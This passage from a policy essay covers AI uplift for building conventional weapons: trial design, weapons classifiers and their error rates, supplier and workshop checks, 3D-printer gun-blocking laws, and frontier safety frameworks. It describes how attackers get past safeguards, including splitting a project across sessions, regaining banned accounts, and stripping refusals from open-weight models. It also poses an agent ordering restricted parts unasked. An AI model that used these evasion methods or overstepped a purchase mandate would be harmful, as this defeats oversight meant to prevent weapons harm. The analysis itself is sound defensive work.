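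The crash also doesn't show that beginners usually fail. With one failure in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. Journalists who try such projects can also sell a story whether or not the machine works. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits the Future of Life Institute, which produced a well-known film about killer drones, with supporting its work. The most useful part of the account is the record of how the time was spent, which a proper trial could check.

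### Tests that evaluators can run safely

Evaluators can run such a trial without a weapon by taking a harmless object and adding the conditions an attacker would face. Participants building the greenhouse sensor might get one order of boards instead of several, so they have to find mistakes in their design before ordering. They might have to work from a parts list that lacks several common components, or work without asking anyone for help.

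A trial with four groups could test whether lack of skill is the main obstacle to making an object. Half the participants would get a model and half would get only the internet. Within each half, the organisers would give some people all the parts and a workshop, and leave the rest to find their own on a fixed budget. Suppose the model raised the success rate from 30% to 60% among people given parts and a workshop, but only from 10% to 13% among the rest. That would suggest that the model does little to overcome a lack of parts and equipment. The result would still understate this obstacle for a weapon, because weapon parts are harder to get than harmless ones such as temperature sensors.

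Several matched tasks are better than one. If uplift on a weather station and a music box predicts uplift on a camera stand that the evaluators held back, they have some reason to trust the method on a fourth, similar object. Vaccaro and colleagues would also like to predict uplift from ordinary benchmark scores, since developers release new models faster than anyone can run trials. That requires data from many past trials, and they found only nine published comparisons on harmful tasks, none about conventional weapons. Among the comparisons that reported a ratio, it ranged from 0.94 to 2.5.

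Missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, instead of the usual 80%. They suggest a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example of such an effect. In the formula for the sensor trial, the higher chance of detection raises the multiplier from 7.85 to 13. If 5% of people succeed without a model, detecting a rise to 25% would take 77 people in each group, and detecting a rise to 10% would take 715. The smaller trial is affordable, but it could easily miss a tripling of the success rate, which would be serious for a sufficiently destructive weapon.

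Evaluators can also stay safe by testing single stages. For example, they can plant faults in a harmless circuit and count how many a beginner finds with and without a model. If stages have to resemble the dangerous work more closely, evaluators can take each one from a different object, so that nobody could assemble the answers into one design. But testing stages separately can't detect problems in fitting them together, which is where OpenAI's device for talking to Codex ran into difficulty.

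Simulation allows far more attempts than physical testing, and nobody can be hurt during the test. But its output can still be dangerous. Flight software that works in a realistic simulator may need few changes to fly a real drone, whereas a simulated bracket still has to be made. Evaluators who run tests like Anthropic's therefore have to store the programs that the models write as securely as they would store a weapon design, and decide beforehand what result would make them stop.

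Evaluators also have to decide what to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register of studies. Independent reviewers would check each study's plan before it began, and only approved auditors could read the details. The public would get the scores, the conditions and the uncertainty, while the tasks, transcripts and working designs stayed private. Outsiders could not repeat such a study, so they would have to rely heavily on the reviewers. Safety does not justify much of the present secrecy. Only one of the nine comparisons released its data, and four did not give the number of participants, which would not help an attacker.

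## Safeguards and rules against dangerous fabrication

Someone who builds a weapon with a model's help usually deals with several companies. They ask a developer's model for a design, buy parts from suppliers, and either send a drawing to a workshop or run a machine themselves. Each step gives somebody a chance to stop the build, but the people at each step have different information about it.

| Control point | Who can act | What they can see | Cost to legitimate makers |
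|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, through training and filters | The text and files of a conversation | Refusals of harmless engineering work |
| Account | The developer or a reseller | Location, payment, identity if checked, and any stored requests | Identity checks and less privacy |
| Parts and materials | Suppliers and customs officers | The goods, the buyer and the stated use | Paperwork, delays and refused orders |
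| Fabrication service | Workshop staff | The drawing, material and quantity | Questions about confidential designs |
| Machine | The manufacturer or owner | The file for the current job | Blocked jobs and dearer machines |
| Possession or use | Police and courts | The finished object | Little, if the law is clear |

The evidence is clearer towards the bottom of the table, but there is less time left to prevent harm. Police can recognise a finished gun, whereas a request for motor-control code could come from someone building many different products.

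Several checks stop more dangerous projects than one. If three independent checks each stopped half of all dangerous projects, only one in eight would get through. In practice, more would get through, because someone who hides their purpose well enough to get past the model will probably get past the supplier too.

### What a weapons classifier can recognise

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026 bans using Claude to design, modify or test weapons, write targeting software, arm drones or get around export controls. Developers enforce such bans partly with classifiers, separate models that estimate whether a conversation falls into a forbidden category. In September 2026, Anthropic announced new classifiers for weapons development and said they would be imperfect because the same engineering has peaceful uses.

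Anthropic has published more detail about its classifier for nuclear weapons queries. The US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test cases. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test cases were weapons queries, because the only errors were the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed, and those made up 3.8% of all test cases.

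Real conversations contain a far smaller share of dangerous requests than test sets do, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose one engineering conversation in 10,000 concerns a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be right. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, about half its flags would be right. A test with 100 harmless examples can't tell these two classifiers apart, because a classifier that raises no false alarms on them could plausibly still have a false alarm rate of up to about 3%.

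Requests about nuclear weapons are also easier for a classifier to recognise than requests about conventional ones, because nuclear weapons have a specialised vocabulary that few other projects share. With conventional weapons, software that steers a drone towards a vehicle has a lot in common with software that keeps a film crew's drone pointed at a cyclist. Making the classifier stricter will block more film crews, and making it more lenient will let through more attackers who conceal their purpose. To reduce both errors, the developer needs more information about the user or their other requests.

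### Who is asking, and what else they have asked

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in biology. Its classifier largely let through two research projects on toxins and venoms, as designed, because the work could lead to medicines as well as poisons. Anthropic now argues that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

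The policy lists verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences but none for mechanical or electronic engineering. A similar programme for engineers would help people whose harmless work resembles weapons development, such as a university rocketry team. Verification would be easy for a company or university but harder for someone working alone in a garage, who has no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic does specify that being blocked is not in itself a violation.

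Information about earlier requests matters because an attacker can split a project into parts that each look harmless. The group in Yemen that developed guided weapons with Claude spread its work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic found the Russian procurement case particularly hard to detect because its requests looked ordinary.

A simple calculation shows how much the pieces can reveal together. Suppose one project in 10,000 is dangerous, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a dangerous project as from a harmless one. A reviewer who sees one such request should put the chance of danger at about 0.02%. If ten requests of this strength come from the same project, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

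odds = (1/9,999) × 1,024 ≈ 0.10,

which is a probability of about 9%. Ten companies that each saw one request would all still be at 0.02%.

Even if a suspect has a 9% chance of being dangerous, about ten of every eleven suspects are innocent, so it is more sensible to look closer or ask a question than to ban them. Real requests are also rarely independent. An ordinary drone company will make many drone-related requests, and a reviewer who treats each one as independent evidence will badly overestimate the danger.

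Somebody also has to be able to connect the requests. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. These agreements protect unreleased designs, but Anthropic found that a platform serving foreign virologists used one to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic argues that developers need at least basic records to detect misuse. Records won't always help, since eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to a Russia-based team developing a drone swarm had done only ordinary freelance work.

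Closing accounts is a weak safeguard. After Anthropic banned the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. A ban still delays the attacker, and investigating the accounts gives the developer information to share with other companies and the authorities.

### Models that run outside the developer's control

None of these checks on conversations and accounts applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The user can also remove any separate filter and retrain the model not to refuse. Anthropic reports that a China-based user who developed electronic-warfare software with Claude also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Banning that user from Claude would not have ended their access to that model.

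This shifts the burden to suppliers, workshops, machine makers and the police. Their task is also harder because they can't see the conversation with the model, which is often the clearest statement of what the person making the object wants. Anthropic calls for urgent research into safeguards that work on open-weight models. It also suggests that policymakers look for ways to make society more resilient and better equip law enforcement. Until safeguards for open-weight models exist, a country that relies mainly on developers' filters is protected only from people who use those developers' models.

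### Suppliers, workshops and the example of DNA screening

Suppliers can check who is buying something and where it is going. The Russian procurement manager's emails described the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation and gave Russia as the delivery destination, which should make a careful seller of sensitive equipment ask questions. For common parts, such checks would take far more work than they are worth. A distributor that ships thousands of small motors a day can't investigate each buyer, and a motor that drives a greenhouse fan may also suit many other machines.

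Workshop staff see the part itself, but usually only that one part. A drawing of a bracket shows its holes and thickness, but not what the bracket will hold. Staff can ask about its use, but customers can lie, and even honest ones may want to keep an unreleased product secret.

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem and have done more to address it. A customer sends the company a genetic sequence as text. Many companies compare it with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer has a plausible reason to want it. If an order looks worrying, a specialist reviews it. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced.

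DNA screening is an encouraging model, but it would be harder to apply to workshops. DNA companies are a small industry with specialised equipment, and most of their customers belong to institutions, whereas almost every town has somebody who can cut metal, and many homes have a 3D printer. A DNA sequence can also be compared directly with a known dangerous one, but the danger of a mechanical part may depend on what someone attaches to it. Even DNA screening has trouble catching new sequences that do the same job as a known dangerous one, and orders that a customer splits between companies. Workshops would face both problems more often.

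The best candidates for DNA-style screening are therefore the few materials and machines that are hard to replace in a dangerous project. Checks on these would affect far fewer people than a rule requiring every workshop to question every customer.

### Export controls on precise machines

Governments already restrict exports of some machine tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, lists machine tools partly by how many axes they can move at once and how precisely they return to a position. A manufacturer in a member country normally needs a licence to export a listed machine. In September 2024, the United States added some advanced metal 3D printers to its own export controls.

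These rules barely affect hobbyists, because most home machines are far below the limits. They also do little to stop a domestic buyer, since they apply when equipment or technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. They are aimed mainly at foreign weapons programmes that need very precise parts. AI could make the rules less effective if software allowed a less precise machine to make those parts. The corrections to titanium blades that Hoang and colleagues simulated are some evidence that this is possible.

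### Printers that refuse to print guns

Some US states want to put the check inside the 3D printer. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that about a third of states already ban or regulate home-built guns without serial numbers. For 2023, police notified federal authorities of nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered in crimes, compared with about 1,600 for 2017. The federal report didn't include a count of 3D-printed guns, so these figures can't show how much a printer rule would achieve.

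California's AB 2047, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September 2026, goes furthest on paper. A printer covered by the law would hold each job until an algorithm had checked that the file wouldn't produce a firearm or a device that converts one into a machine gun. But the requirement depends on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) summarises the process, and *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) gives the timetable:

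- By July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must begin checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology.
- If ASTM has, and the department decides that the standard shows blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations.
- The restriction on sales takes effect a year after that.
- If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department no longer has to check.

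If a standard were ready at a first check in July 2027 and the department took all the time it is allowed, the restriction would begin in mid-2030, but without a standard it may never begin.

The printer's algorithm will have the same problem as a weapons classifier. If it blocks only known gun files, it will miss new designs, which AI models make easier to produce. A broader rule that blocks anything with a similar shape may mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components, a risk that Udinmwen (2026) discusses in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*. Existing printers are exempt, and by Lieb's figures there are already more than 3 million printers worldwide.

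The law's coverage is also uneven. It defines a 3D printer as a machine that builds an object in layers from "a resin or similar material", which excludes CNC mills and leaves it unclear whether some industrial printers are covered. Earlier versions exempted printers sold only to aerospace, medical and other engineering companies, but the final law exempts only those used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry. The Department of Justice can add exemptions, but a company without one might have to let blocking software inspect its unreleased parts.

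Legislators removed some of the harsher provisions. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* describes a version that made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this would effectively criminalise third-party open-source software. The summary of the signed law doesn't include that offence.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law on 27 May 2026. Before manufacturers have to do anything, a state task force must determine whether the technology can work and then recommend standards. Other parts of the law, which don't depend on the technology, make it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute blueprints for illegal printed guns, and require police to report the printed guns they recover, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed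 Guns* (2026). Those reports should eventually provide the figures missing from the federal count.

Colorado's new law, HB26-1144, bans people from using a 3D printer or similar device to make a firearm or firearm component. A first violation is a misdemeanour and later ones are felonies, according to EIN Presswire's *CO Dems’ Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns*, a statement from the law's sponsors. Tom's Hardware also lists Washington among the states with similar bills.

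Supporters of blocking technology want to stop people from printing guns in the first place. Everytown, a gun control group, points to 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns found in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. David Tobin, who runs a community manufacturing group, replies that printing such guns is already illegal and that states should enforce existing laws. Colorado's approach places almost no burden on lawful printer owners, but it depends on someone discovering the crime. California's approach could prevent some crimes that nobody would discover, if the algorithm works. Its legislators were sensible to delay the requirement until there is evidence that it does.

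### What the frontier frameworks cover

None of these laws applies to the models. The main rules for models come from frontier safety frameworks, in which developers state which abilities would require stronger safeguards, and from laws that make large developers publish such frameworks.

As of July 2026, the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is meant to meet legal requirements including California's SB 53, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

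Other frameworks and rules have similar lists.

| Document | Risks it singles out |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
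| California's SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, loss of control |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also singles out CBRN weapons and harmful conduct by models that act without human oversight. None of these documents sets a threshold for fabrication or conventional weapons.

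The EU code and SB 53 leave some room to cover conventional weapons. Developers that sign the EU code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, and a company could decide that conventional weapons are one. SB 53 could apply if a model acting without oversight committed murder or assault, but only if the incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. It wouldn't apply if a person used a model's advice to build a conventional weapon and killed or injured as many people with it.

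### The case for and against a new threshold

Anthropic bans weapons work and runs classifiers even though it has no threshold for this ability. Without a threshold, however, it has no commitment to test models for the ability before release and respond to the results. Anthropic introduced its new weapons classifiers after it found people misusing Claude, and a threshold might have led it to introduce them earlier. A published threshold would also let outsiders see whether a company had kept its commitment.

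One objection is that the harms are too small. OpenAI reserves its main categories for harms on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and one home-built weapon rarely comes close. Developers have limited time for testing, and more categories could draw attention away from the catastrophes that the frameworks exist to prevent. This objection is weaker for software, because a single guidance program can run on any number of drones.

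Another objection is that engineering ability is too general to restrict. Any model that can design a good synthesizer might cross a threshold for making physical objects, and the safeguards would then mainly restrict people making synthesizers. Many people who develop weapons also do so legally. Anthropic's policy allows it to agree to different restrictions with some government customers, so even the company with the ban treats the danger as depending partly on who is using the model.

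These objections are convincing against a threshold for fabrication in general, but not against a narrower one for conventional weapons. Developers could base the narrower threshold on simulated tests of weapons software, which Anthropic has already shown are possible. Nobody has measured how much models help people build such weapons, so crossing the threshold should at first lead to closer monitoring, checks on some users and a public notice. Stricter limits should follow if later evidence justifies them.

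### Evidence, testing and publication

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can't say the same of its current models, so it has added stronger safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for conclusive evidence of danger. If developers applied the same rule to engineering and acted whenever they couldn't rule out danger, they would have to restrict almost every capable model, because any of them might help someone with some weapon.

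A better rule for engineering would require stronger evidence for responses that do more harm to legitimate users. A high score on a simulated weapons task could be enough to start monitoring, which interrupts nobody's work. Refusing broad categories of engineering questions would harm many legitimate makers, so it should require a trial that found substantial uplift, or repeated cases of misuse. Misuse is the most direct evidence that attackers find a model useful, but waiting for it delays the response.

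The nuclear classifier suggests how governments and companies could share the testing. The agency knew what dangerous questions look like, Anthropic knew how to build the classifier, and synthetic test cases let them work together without either disclosing everything. A defence agency could do the same for conventional weapons. Tests of printer-blocking software need gun files, which people may not freely distribute in California. AB 2047 therefore protects people from civil liability if they share the files solely to develop or test the technology. Companies that sell blocking software benefit if it passes the tests, so an independent laboratory should run them. The tests should include thousands of ordinary parts.

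Developers and printer makers can publish error rates without revealing the test questions or the gun files. The most useful figures would be the share of dangerous requests that the system failed to block and the share of ordinary engineering requests that it blocked. Anthropic's September announcement gives neither figure for its weapons classifiers.

### Who answers for an agent's order

Suppose a hobbyist tells an agent to buy everything a project needs, and the agent orders a restricted component the hobbyist has never heard of. The hobbyist will probably have to pay for it, because the law in most US states allows software to make a contract on behalf of the person using it. It is harder to say whether anyone has broken the law.

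Many offences depend on what a person knew. A California Department of Justice (2025) bulletin describes a new crime and a new ground for civil action, both covering people who cause or facilitate the unlawful manufacture of firearms. The crime requires someone to act knowingly or willfully, while the civil rule also covers recklessness, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). If an agent ordered gun parts that nobody had asked for, the customer might not have known and the developer might never have seen the order. The agent itself can't be prosecuted. Courts would then have to decide whether it was reckless to let the agent buy things unsupervised.

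Each party could be responsible for what it controls. The customer knows the purpose of the project and should answer for it. The company that runs the agent decides what the agent can buy without approval and should keep a record of its orders. The developer should answer for faults it knew about and left in the model, and the seller should answer for ignoring warning signs in the order.

Anthropic already requires that a qualified person be able to watch hazardous equipment and stop it at any time, and that the machine go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits on speed, force or temperature must work independently of the model. A similar rule for purchases could require a named person to approve orders for restricted goods, with the seller's own system holding each order until that person approves it. Unrestricted goods such as resistors and screws would not need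 this approval.

Such a rule would prevent accidents and make it harder to blame the software, but it would do less against deliberate deception. For example, the Russian procurement manager, who had agents collect prices for about 40 items per tender, would presumably have approved every order.
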